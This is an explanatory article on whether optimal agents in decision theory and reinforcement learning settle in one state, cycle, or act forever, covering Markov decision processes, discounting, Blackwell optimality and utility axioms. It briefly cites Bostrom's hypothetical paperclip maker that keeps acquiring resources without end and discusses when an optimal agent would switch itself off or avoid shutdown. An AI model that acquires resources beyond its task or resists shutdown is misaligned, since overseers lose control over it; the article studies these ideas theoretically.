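# Do optimal agents settle into a best state or keep acting forever?

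## What it means for an optimal agent to stop

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn to act from rewards), an optimal agent always chooses the course of action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number assigned to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Such an agent may act over many steps, perhaps without end. In the long run, it might reach the best available situation and remain there, repeat a cycle, switch itself off, or keep working for as long as it exists.

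There are two conflicting intuitions about whether an optimal agent stops. One is that a maximizer in the best possible state has no reason to leave, since every move would take it somewhere worse. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in one particular state and 0 everywhere else. Its best plan is to go to that state and stay there.

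The other intuition is that a maximizer always has something left to improve. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before. But as long as checking uses up nothing the machine values, and no other action has a higher expected utility, it keeps checking and acquiring the resources to do so. Similarly, Bostrom argues that an agent that cares only about its home planet could keep strengthening the planet's defences indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns.

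These examples are consistent because the agents face different problems. The agent in the first example can see which state it is in and can stay there. The paperclip maker is never quite certain that it has succeeded, so its expected utility can always increase slightly. Whether a maximizer settles down often depends on such details, which the standard definitions make explicit.

### States, rewards and policies

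Most of the theory uses a model called a Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision Processes*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), introduces it with the example of Sam, who must decide every weekend whether to party or relax.

A *state* describes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. Sam's model has two states, healthy and sick. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state, here partying or relaxing. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step. A healthy Sam gets 10 from partying and 7 from relaxing, while a sick Sam gets 2 and 0. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. If Sam is healthy, the chance of being healthy the following weekend is 0.7 after partying and 0.95 after relaxing. If Sam is sick, those chances are 0.1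 and 0.5.

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, with the condition that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains that this condition restricts what can count as a state, not the world being modelled. If Sam's chance of recovery depended on how long the illness had already lasted, "sick" would leave out necessary information, and the modeller would have to add the number of weeks to the state.

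A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. One of Sam's trajectories might begin with healthy, party, 10, sick, relax, 0, healthy. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "party if healthy, relax if sick". With two states and two actions, Sam has four possible policies.

To compare policies, the agent has to turn a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … into a single number. Adding them up is the obvious method, and it works when the process is sure to end. It breaks down for a process that goes on forever, because a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 100 at every step both add up to infinity. There are two usual remedies. The first is to multiply the worth of a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each further step of delay:

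V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever then has a finite worth, S. This is 1 now plus the same stream starting one step later, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. We can also read γ as the probability that the agent survives each step.

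The other remedy is the *average reward*, the reward per step in the long run. Anything that happens only finitely often doesn't affect it. *Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent that receives 1,000,000 once and then 1 at every later step. Its average reward is 1, the same as that of an agent that receives 0 first and then 1 at every later step. Only the final pattern of behaviour counts, however long the agent takes to reach it and however much reward it loses on the way. An optimal agent can therefore settle in different states of the same world depending on whether its rewards are discounted or averaged. Both methods assume that utility comes from rewards collected step by step, but it could in principle depend on the agent's whole history in some other way.

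An *optimal policy* is one whose expected utility no other policy exceeds. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one, but some other problems have none. With γ = 0.8, Sam's optimal policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. When sick, Sam gives up an immediate reward of 2 for partying and takes 0, because relaxing makes recovery five times as likely. Under this optimal policy, Sam never settles in either state and keeps moving at random between healthy and sick for as long as the process runs.

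### Absorbing states and states that can be held

An *absorbing state* is one that no action can leave. A *state that can be held* is one in which at least one action keeps the agent there, though other actions may let it leave. Turner and colleagues call a state that can be held a "1-cycle", meaning that at least one action leads back to it with certainty. They call a state terminal if every action leads back to it. Every absorbing state can be held, but most states that can be held are not absorbing. A robot idling in the middle of a room is holding a state that isn't absorbing, because it could drive off at the next step. A shut-down robot is, in the usual model, in an absorbing state, and so is the player in the video game Pac-Man once the "game over" screen appears.

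Textbooks normally give an absorbing state a reward of zero. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses this convention to cover tasks that end and tasks that continue with one theory. A game that gives a reward of 1 on each of three moves and then ends has the endless reward sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which sums to 3 whether we stop counting when the game ends or continue forever.

Giving the absorbing state a reward of 0 is convenient, but it can affect which policy is optimal. Suppose a robot in a maze receives −1 for every step before it escapes, and escape ends the task. The absorbing state, at 0 a step, is better than anywhere in the maze, so an optimal robot escapes as quickly as it can. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for each step inside the maze and leaves the end state at 0, every step inside gives +1, and the optimal robot stays in the maze forever. In a task with no end,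 adding the same constant to every reward would not change which discounted policy is best. So an agent's apparent eagerness or reluctance to finish may reflect only where the designer placed the zero. Turner and colleagues avoid the convention and allow a terminal state to have any reward.

### Ending, doing nothing and holding a state

In everyday speech, "the agent stopped" can mean that it no longer exists, that it exists but does nothing, or that it keeps working to maintain one condition. What we can conclude about optimal agents depends on which of these we mean.

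In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define an agent as dead when it receives no more percepts (observations with their rewards) and takes no more actions. They study agents that use models of the world in which the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of receiving no percept, and without a new percept it has nothing to respond to and cannot act again.

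They then construct a second model, in which death is an ordinary event. They add a "death percept" with a reward of 0, assign it the missing 5 per cent, and make it repeat forever once it occurs. Every policy has the same value in both models because an endless run of zeros adds nothing to the sum. For an agent that maximizes value, death is therefore equivalent to entering an absorbing state with reward 0, even though its original model doesn't specify a reward for death. This equivalence allows the rest of the theory to treat death as another state.

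Doing nothing is different from ending, because the agent can still act later. An agent in an MDP picks an action at every step, so doing nothing has to be one of the available actions. The recycling robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which collects empty cans in an office, can search for cans, recharge, or wait for someone to bring it one. Searching brings in more cans on average but drains the battery, and a robot that runs out of charge has to be rescued, which gives a reward of −3. Waiting doesn't use any charge. A robot that waits all afternoon has stopped acting in the everyday sense, but it still observes its surroundings and could start searching at any moment.

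Agents can also hold a state by acting, which may take constant effort. The same textbook chapter describes a cart that must move back and forth along a track to keep a hinged pole from falling. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, its best policy is to balance the pole for as long as possible. The pole would stay nearly still while the controller made a correction at every step.

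Molina (2020), in *What is an intelligent system?*, distinguishes achievement goals, which an agent discards once it achieves them, from maintenance goals, which it keeps after success. A thermostat has a maintenance goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between transient goals, which direct an agent to a specific target, and invariant goals, which it must satisfy continuously. Only achievement and transient goals give the agent a point at which it has finished.

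An agent doesn't always have to act constantly to maintain a state, however. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes a Mars robot that must keep its fuel above a threshold. Under a "reactive" maintenance goal, the robot refuels only after the level has dropped too low, so it may do nothing about fuel for long stretches. Under a "proactive" goal, it must also avoid situations that would make the fuel drop that low, which gives it more to do. Its precautions could grow, like the planetary defences in Bostrom's example, so an agent that only wants to keep things as they are may still be extremely busy.

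An MDP does not always distinguish doing nothing from acting to hold a state, because both can appear as an action that leads from a state back to itself. Whether an agent stays in one state also depends on how finely the model divides states. If "pole upright" is a single state, the cart's controller holds it. If the state includes the cart's exact position and speed, the controller passes through a long series of different states without holding any of them. So even if a theorem shows that an optimal agent will stay in one state, the agent may still be quite active. Concluding that it is at rest requires checking what the modeller counted as a state.

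### A robot with three destinations

A small example shows these distinctions together. A robot begins in a state that gives no reward, and it has an exact model of its world. It can go to a dock, go on patrol, or switch itself off.

| Destination | What the robot can do there | Reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Stay, or return to the start | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, … while it stays |
| Patrol | Alternate between two posts, with no other choice | 0.4, 1, 0.4, 1, … |
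| Off | Nothing; it cannot leave | 0, 0, 0, … |

The off state is absorbing, and by the equivalence that Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved, it can represent the robot's end as an agent. The robot can also stay at the dock, either by parking and doing nothing or, if the dock is on a slope, by running its motors to keep from rolling away. The table would look the same in both cases. On patrol the robot cannot stay at either post, so it never stops in any sense, although its behaviour settles into a fixed pattern.

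The best state in this world is the richer of the two posts, which gives a reward of 1 per step. The robot must pass through the poorer post to reach it and cannot stay once it arrives, so the advice to find the best state and stay in it doesn't help. It must choose between a steady, moderate reward and an alternating one that starts low, and the better choice depends on its discount factor.

### Kinds of evidence, and the limits of the ideal

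Some evidence about where optimal agents end up comes from theorems. In a fully specified model, one can prove which behaviour is best, and economists and control engineers have done this for long-run planning problems and MDPs. Thought experiments such as the paperclip maker cover situations that are harder to formalize, including shutdown and agents that gain control of their own reward. They expose hidden assumptions well but are much weaker as predictions. Researchers also run experiments in which they train agents in simple environments and record whether they finish, loop or carry on.

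No one has built an agent that is optimal in the sense the theorems use. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says an exact solution would require an accurate model of the environment, enough computing power to calculate it, and states that contain everything relevant. At least one of these is usually missing, so learning systems approximate the solution. The agents that Martin and colleagues analyse are even less practical, because no computer program could carry out their calculations in full. Turner and colleagues accept that even policies with superhuman performance are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

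Conclusions about optimal agents probably apply to trained agents better in some situations than in others. TD-Gammon, a program that learned to play backgammon at a very high level, may well have chosen bad moves in a large share of all possible positions, because those positions never came up in games against experts. Other trained agents may also act suboptimally, especially in situations they rarely encountered in training. These could easily include having already finished the task or having an off switch within reach.

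## Where optimal behaviour ends up in finite decision processes

The robot with three destinations has five states: the start, the dock, the two patrol posts and off. Like every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, its world has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state. The robot therefore never needs to remember where it has been, and its behaviour must eventually repeat.

### Why the present state is enough

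When an agent returns to a state, it has the same actions to choose from as before, and they lead to the same states with the same probabilities and rewards. A constant discount factor also gives tomorrow the same weight relative to today as it did on the first visit. An action that was best the first time is therefore still best.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the result also holds for average reward. In both cases, some policy that assigns one fixed action to each state does at least as well as any policy that uses the agent's whole history or picks actions at random.

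A finite MDP has only finitely many such policies. The robot has six, from three choices at the start and two at the dock. One could compare them all, but policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, is quicker. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes its steps for average reward, and the discounted version is similar. It starts with an arbitrary policy and calculates the value of every state under it. Wherever a different action would give a higher sum of immediate reward and discounted later value, the method switches to that action. Then it repeats the calculation with the new policy.

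Each round raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy comes up twice and the procedure must stop. It stops at a policy that can't be improved by changing the action in a single state. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove that such a policy is optimal. If any other policy did better in some state, changing the action in just one state would already improve the current policy.

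There may be other optimal policies. If two neighbouring states both give a reward of 0.6 per step and an agent can stay in either, it loses nothing by moving between them in a pattern that never repeats. So when actions tie, we know that an optimal agent could settle down without losing anything, but not whether it does.

### Every path runs into a cycle

In a deterministic world, each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Suppose such a world has n states, and an agent follows a policy that depends only on the current state. After n steps the agent has made n + 1 visits to states, counting the start, so by the pigeonhole principle it has visited at least one state twice. On the second visit it takes the same action as on the first and reaches the same next state. The same is true of every step that follows, so the agent repeats the same cycle forever.

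An agent with a fixed policy in a finite deterministic world eventually repeats a cycle of states. Settling in one state is a cycle of length one, in which the agent either chooses to stay or is in an absorbing state and has no choice. The robot's six policies lead to only four cycles: staying at the dock, shuttling between the dock and the start, patrolling, and remaining off.

In a random world, the same action can lead to different states, so the sequence of states may never repeat exactly. Only the set of states the agent visits, and the share of time it spends in each, become fixed. A set of states is *recurrent* under a policy if the agent can't leave it and keeps returning to every state in it. From any state outside every recurrent set, the agent has a positive probability of entering one in fewer than n steps, where n is the number of states. It gets this chance again and again,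 so the probability that it stays outside forever is zero.

We can calculate the shares for Sam, who chooses between partying and relaxing each weekend. Under the policy "party if healthy, relax if sick", a healthy Sam falls sick with probability 0.3 and a sick Sam recovers with probability 0.5. In the long run, Sam must fall sick as often as Sam recovers, so 0.3 times the healthy share equals 0.5 times the sick share. Sam is therefore healthy on 62.5 per cent of weekends and sick on 37.5 per cent. The average reward is 0.625 × 10, or 6.25.

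If there are several recurrent sets, chance may decide which one the agent enters. An absorbing state is a recurrent set with a single member. If a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal breakdown at each step, whatever it does, it will last 1,000 steps on average and will certainly break down eventually. We therefore can't infer from its final state what it was trying to achieve.

### When holding beats cycling

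The intuition that a maximizer should find the best state and stay there is correct for a cycle if the agent can stay in any state and rewards depend only on the state. Let r be the highest reward on the cycle. An agent that follows the cycle until it first reaches a state with reward r, and then stays there, receives at least as much reward at every step as one that follows the same path forever.

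Up to that moment the two agents receive identical rewards. Afterwards the second agent gets r at every step, while the first gets r or less. The second agent's total reward is therefore at least as high under any discount factor, and so is its average. If some state on the cycle gives a reward below r, holding is strictly better for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The argument requires only that the agent can hold the best state on the cycle.

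Turner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose an agent starts in state A and can stay in A, or move to state B and stay there, or alternate between them, with γ = 1/2. If it stays in A, it makes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 discounted visits to A. If it moves to B and stays there, it makes 1 to A and 1 to B. If it alternates, it makes 4/3 to A and 2/3 to B, which is the average of the other two plans' counts with a weight of 1/3 on staying in A and 2/3 on moving to B. Whatever the rewards, the value of alternating is therefore the same weighted average of the other two plans' values. It can't exceed both, so alternating may tie for best but is never the only best plan.

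The condition that rewards depend only on the state matters because staying in a state may take effort. Suppose an agent alternates between two states with rewards of 1 and 0.8, for an average of 0.9 per step. If staying in the better state uses fuel that reduces the reward by 0.3 at every step, staying yields only 0.7 per step, and an agent that cares about the long run should keep moving.

### The cycle with the highest mean

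When the agent can't stay in the best state, the states around it matter too. If the agent ends in a cycle, its average reward is the mean of the rewards on that cycle, because the rewards it collected on the way there don't affect its long-run average. An agent that maximizes average reward should therefore head for the reachable cycle with the highest mean.

This cycle doesn't have to include the best state. Suppose a mine yields a reward of 10 per visit, but the agent then needs nine steps without reward to get back to it. The mine averages 1 per step, so an agent that can get a steady 2 per step elsewhere should ignore it.

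Tranos and Proutiere (2021), in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a route that passes through some states several times cannot do better than the best simple cycle, which visits no state twice. They split any complicated cycle into simple ones. Its mean reward per step is then the average of theirs, weighted by length. For example, if a figure of eight has a two-step loop with a mean of 0.7 and a three-step loop with a mean of 0.5, its overall mean is 0.58, so the agent would do better to stay on the first loop.

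Even a modest graph can have a huge number of simple cycles, but an algorithm that Richard Karp published in 1978 finds the best mean without listing them. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) sets out the version for maximization. Let n be the number of states, and let D_k(s) be the highest total reward on any path of exactly k steps from the start to state s. Then

best mean = max over s of [ min over k < n of (D_n(s) − D_k(s)) / (n − k) ]

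A path of n steps among n states must contain a cycle. Roughly, the formula compares the total on this path with the totals on shorter paths to the same state, and divides each difference by the number of extra steps. The running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of arrows between them.

For the robot, n is 5. If we count each reward on arrival, the best totals for reaching the poorer post in 1, 3, 4 and 5 steps are 0.4, 1.8, 1.6 and 3.2, and no path gets there in exactly 2. The differences per extra step are (3.2 − 0.4)/4 = 0.7, (3.2 − 1.8)/2 = 0.7 and (3.2 − 1.6)/1 = 1.6, so the smallest is 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the dock and less for the remaining states, so the best mean is 0.7, which is the mean of the patrol.

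### How patient the robot has to be

On average reward, then, the robot should patrol, by 0.7 to 0.6. With discounting, the answer depends on γ, because the patrol begins with its poorer post. Counting from the step on which the robot arrives, the two plans are worth

dock = 0.6 / (1 − γ)

patrol = (0.4 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

In the second formula, each round of the patrol counts as a single reward of 0.4 + γ, repeated every two steps. Multiplying both values by 1 − γ² shows that patrolling is better when 0.4 + γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ, which means γ > 1/2. A robot with γ below 1/2 parks at the dock and never leaves, although it could return to the start and go on patrol at any time.

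Now suppose the robot can also hold the richer post. Once there, it has no reason to leave, by the argument about holding the best state on a cycle. The plan is then worth 0.4 + γ/(1 − γ), which beats the dock when γ is above 1/3.

| Plan | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0.86 | 1.20 | 6.00 | 0.6 |
| Alternate between the posts | 0.77 | 1.20 | 6.84 | 0.7 |
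| Hold the richer post, if possible | 0.83 | 1.40 | 9.40 | 1.0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot with γ = 0.9 thus patrols forever in the original world, but comes to rest at the richer post if it can stay there. Its preferences and patience are the same in both cases, and only the available moves differ. An observer could mistake the patrolling for a sign that the robot values activity for its own sake.

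### Moving the zero point of reward

Switching off comes last in every column of the table, but as with the robot in the maze, this depends on which reward level the designer sets as zero. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from every reward the robot receives while it is running. The dock now gives −0.4 per step, and the patrol alternates between −0.6 and 0. If switching off ends the sum, the robot's total from then on is 0, which is better than any of the negative totals it could get by staying on, so the optimal robot switches itself off under every discount factor.

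If the off state also pays −1 a step, the original ranking returns. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step of an endless process changes the value of every policy by the same amount:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

The differences between policies stay as they were. If the rewards stop after T steps, however, the change is

c (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This amount depends on T, which depends on the policy, so a positive c favours policies that last longer and a negative c favours policies that end sooner. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are favoured, because it scales all values equally.

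The effect of the shift can depend on the agent's discount factor γ. If the designer subtracts 0.65 instead of 1, the dock gives a reward of −0.05 per step and the patrol's rewards alternate between −0.25 and 0.35. A robot with γ above 5/7 (about 0.71) still goes on patrol because the discounted gain at the second post outweighs the loss at the first. With a lower γ, it switches off.

For an agent that can end the process, a reward of 0 therefore represents the value of having ended it. A separate question, relevant to whether optimal agents accept shutdown, is how often an absorbing state is best across many possible reward functions.

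### When every step has a cost

In many practical problems the designer wants the agent to finish, as when a delivery van should reach its address or a program should return its answer. A natural model gives each step a cost and makes the destination an absorbing state with no cost. The agent tries to reach the destination at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. This is the stochastic shortest path problem. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, published by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis in 1991, gives the standard analysis. In an early example, which Eaton and Zadeh called a problem of pursuit, a pursuer tries to catch a target that moves at random. The state is the pair of their positions, and the process ends when the pursuer reaches the target.

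Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy *proper* if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state. They allow steps with negative costs, which are gains, but their two main assumptions are that at least one proper policy exists and that every policy that isn't proper has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. If each state also has finitely many actions, these assumptions guarantee that an optimal proper policy exists. In a deterministic world, the second assumption means that every cycle that avoids the destination has a positive total cost. An agent that kept cycling would accumulate unlimited cost, so an optimal agent goes to the destination.

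The requirement on cycles is stricter than it may appear. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis describe a world with two states besides the destination. The agent can move back and forth between them for a reward of 0, and from one of them it can move to the destination for a one-time reward of 1, so leaving is optimal.

However, suppose the agent estimates that being in either state is worth 5. Leaving brings only 1, while moving to the other state brings no reward but seems to keep the 5 available. This estimate satisfies the Bellman equation, which holds for the values in an optimal plan and says that a state is worth the highest available total of immediate reward and later value. Any estimate of 1 or more also satisfies it. An agent that planned with the value of 5 would move between the states forever, expecting a gain that it never collected. Any discount factor below 1 removes the problem, because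 each move would shrink the supposed 5 and only the correct value would satisfy the equation.

Problems in which only stopping has a cost fall outside these assumptions for a similar reason. If that cost is positive, the optimal plan is never to stop. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that a modeller who needs the agent to stop eventually must subtract a large enough constant from all the stopping costs to make them negative, so that the agent gains by stopping.

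*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) explains that discounted problems are a special case of stochastic shortest path problems. We can treat γ as the chance of surviving each step by adding a destination that the agent enters with probability 1 − γ at every step, whatever it does. Every policy is then proper. A robot that patrols forever with γ = 0.9 therefore has the same optimal policy as one that maximizes its undiscounted total reward but has a 10% chance of being stopped at each step, and so lasts ten steps on average.

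### Discount factors close to 1

As γ approaches 1, a discounting agent gives more weight to the distant future, so we might expect it to eventually behave like one that maximizes average reward. Sam's case shows that γ can have to be quite close to 1 before this happens. With γ = 0.8, Sam's best policy is to party when healthy, which gives 6.25 per weekend in the long run. If Sam always relaxed, he would be healthy on 10 weekends out of 11 and average about 6.36. The optimal discounted policy switches to always relaxing only when γ exceeds 30/31, or about 0.968. Below that, the immediate pleasure of a party outweighs the small long-run gain from relaxing.

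In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that such switching must come to an end. His paper "Discrete dynamic programming", whose abstract appears on Celebratio, approached the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones. In every finite MDP, at least one policy is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is now called *Blackwell-optimal*. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a short proof:

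1. For a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a set of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient. Each value is therefore one polynomial in γ divided by another.
2. The difference between the values of two policies has the same form. Unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, because a polynomial has finitely many roots.
3. There are finitely many policies and states, so among all the crossing points below 1, one is the largest. Beyond it no two policies change places, and whichever is best there remains best all the way to 1.

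It follows that the range of γ splits into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is optimal throughout, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes. The same policy can be optimal in several separate intervals. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three plans that all end in an absorbing state with reward 0. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives 0, then 6, then −8. The third gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. The first plan is best when γ is below 1/4, the second when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, although the third ties with it at exactly 3/4. A very impatient agent chooses the first plan because it gives little weight to the later 6, while a very patient agent chooses it because it also gives substantial weight to the −8 that follows.

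An optimal agent can switch between resting and moving in the same way. Allamigeon and colleagues use a world in which the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or go round a fixed loop. If the loop has three steps with rewards of 4, −13 and 10, going round once is worth 4 − 13γ + 10γ², which is positive when γ is below 0.5, negative between 0.5 and 0.8, and positive again above 0.8. As the agent becomes more patient, its optimal behaviour changes from circling to staying put, then back to circling. There is no general rule that patient agents settle down or that they keep moving.

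Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximizes average reward, but some policies that maximize average reward are not Blackwell-optimal. Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1 and escape ends the task. A policy that escapes after ten steps and one that escapes after a million both have a long-run average reward of 0. The quicker policy has a higher discounted return for any discount factor between 0 and 1, so only it can be Blackwell-optimal.

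How close to 1 γ must be depends on the world. For deterministic problems with n states and whole-number rewards between −W and W, Allamigeon and colleagues cite Zwick and Paterson's earlier result that any optimal discounted policy also maximizes average reward once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 8Wn³. Multiplying the robot's rewards by 5 makes them whole numbers with W = 5. Since n is also 5, the bound is 5,000, and any γ above 0.9998 is sure to be enough. The robot's true threshold is γ = 1/2, so the bound can be much stricter than necessary.

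In worlds with random transitions, the required patience can grow exponentially with the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an example in which an agent can rest for a reward of 0, or accept a negative reward to attempt a series of uncertain steps. If every step succeeds, the agent reaches an absorbing state with a reward of 1 per step forever. Any failure sends it back to the beginning. With nine steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, the whole series succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If each attempt gives a reward of −1, a Blackwell-optimal agent keeps trying until it succeeds, while an agent with γ = 0.999999, which looks about a million steps ahead, rests forever. In such a world, the long-run theory gives the wrong prediction for any agent with an ordinary discount factor.

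### Finite, fixed and fully known

The eventual-cycle argument works only if the number of states is finite. If the state includes a count that can rise without limit, such as the number of paperclips made so far, the agent can enter a new state at every step and never repeat one. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, finds that when there are infinitely many states, requiring a policy to terminate can raise the lowest achievable cost. Some infinite-state problems have no optimal policy.

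Even a finite world may be too large for the argument to matter in practice, because the theorem places almost no limit on what happens in the first n steps. A device with 100 on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, it could run for some 40 trillion years without repeating a state. Its policy would still lead to a cycle eventually, but too late for anyone to see it complete one.

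The world's rules must also stay fixed. If the dock's reward falls a little each day as its roof decays, the robot's best action depends on the date as well as its location. The modeller can make the rules fixed again by including the date in the state, but dates never repeat, so the number of states becomes infinite. If the changes repeat in a cycle, the number of states can stay finite. For example, a world that alternates between day and night needs only twice as many states.

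Finally, the agent must know which state it is in and how its world works. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to act on probabilities, which can take infinitely many values. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* shows that Blackwell's result then holds only approximately. For any margin of error, some policy comes within that margin of the best for all γ close enough to 1, but in some problems no single policy is exactly optimal for all such γ. Bostrom's paperclip maker is in a similar position, since the probability it assigns to having made 32 paperclips can keep changing after the paperclips have stopped changing.

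An agent that doesn't know the rewards also never settles completely. Tranos and Proutiere consider an agent that knows where each action leads but has to learn the average rewards from noisy samples. An action outside the best known cycle might be better than its samples suggest, and the agent can only find out by trying it again. They prove that any algorithm that learns well across all such problems must, over T steps, lose reward that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of T. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles this minimum loss. Such an agent keeps leaving the best cycle, but it spends a shrinking share of its time away from it.

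## Utility over end states, running totals and whole histories

The results about holding and cycling assume that utility is a sum or an average of rewards collected at each step. Utility could instead depend only on the final state, or on the whole trajectory, including the order of events. An agent that cares only about the final state gains nothing by cycling on the way there, but cycling may be the goal for an agent with preferences about whole trajectories.

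### Three conditions on preferences

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out which preferences lead to which form of utility. They build on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to each of several outcomes. The theorem requires four things of an agent:

- It can compare any two lotteries.
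- Its comparisons are transitive.
- If it ranks M between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of them it prefers.

Such an agent acts as if it assigned a utility to each outcome and maximized the expected value.

In a process with many steps, the outcomes are whole trajectories, and the four requirements don't constrain how the utilities of different trajectories relate. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's running example, an agent reaches a junction by an upper or a lower route and then leaves by an upper or a lower exit. It might prefer the exit that matches its route, and it would then have to remember at the junction which route it took.

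There are three further conditions, each stronger than the one before. In the formulas, ≿ means "is at least as good as", and τ·L means trajectory τ followed by lottery L.

*Memorylessness* means that the agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures. If τ ends in the state where L and M begin, then

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M

Preferences meet this condition and the original four exactly when some utility function of the following form represents them:

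u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

Here t is a transition from one state to the next, r(t) is its reward, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies the utility of everything that follows. If m(t) is always γ, this is ordinary discounting.

The multipliers allow some odd preferences. Suppose the upper route has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the lower route has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The upper exit is worth 5 and the lower exit 4. The upper option is better when each stage is considered alone, but choosing it twice gives 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, while choosing the lower option twice gives 4.

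*Additivity* rules this out. The agent must be able to replace one past with another inside a gamble without changing its preference:

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if

p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K

Both τ₁ and τ₂ end where L and M begin, and N and K can be any lotteries. Utility is then a running total, u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ).

Additivity implies that every multiplier m(t) is 1. An even chance of τ or nothing is as good as an even chance of nothing or τ. By additivity, the two gambles remain equally good if we put the transition t before the first item in each. The first gamble is then worth half of r(t) + m(t)u(τ), and the second is worth half of r(t) + u(τ). So m(t) = 1, unless u(τ) is 0. Discounting still fits this form if we treat it as a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step.

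*Path-obliviousness* means that only the final state matters. Suppose L and M start from one state and L′ and M′ from another, but L′ leads to each final state with the same probability as L, and M′ with the same probability as M. Then

pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)K

if and only if

pL′ + (1 − p)N ≿ pM′ + (1 − p)K

If every state can be reached from some common starting state, the utility of going from s to s′ is φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns one number to each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and tennis as examples of activities where only the result counts, and figure skating and diving as examples where the performance itself matters.

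| Condition added to the original four | Form of utility | What the designer must specify |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any function of the trajectory | A number for each trajectory |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | Two numbers for each transition |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) | One number for each transition |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(s′) − φ(s) | One number for each state |

### When only the end counts

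Suppose the utility of the robot with three destinations depends only on where it is when the process ends. Let φ be 1 at the richer post, 0.6 at the dock, 0.4 at the poorer post, and 0 at the start and in the off state. A round trip from state s has utility φ(s) − φ(s) = 0, so circling doesn't affect the robot's utility. Its best plan depends on when the process ends.

If the process ends after exactly five steps, a robot that goes straight on patrol finishes at the poorer post. It does better if it goes to the dock, rests there for one step just to pass the time, returns to the start and then goes on patrol, which lets it finish at the richer post. With only three steps, the best it can do is finish at the dock.

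If the process never ends, there is no final state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless trajectory as the limit of the utilities of its longer and longer beginnings. For a robot that stays at the dock, the limit is 0.6. For a robot on patrol, the utilities alternate between 0.4 and 1, so there is no limit. The patrol therefore has no utility, and we can't compare it with the dock. Under this definition, the robot appears to prefer settling down only because some of the alternatives have no utility.

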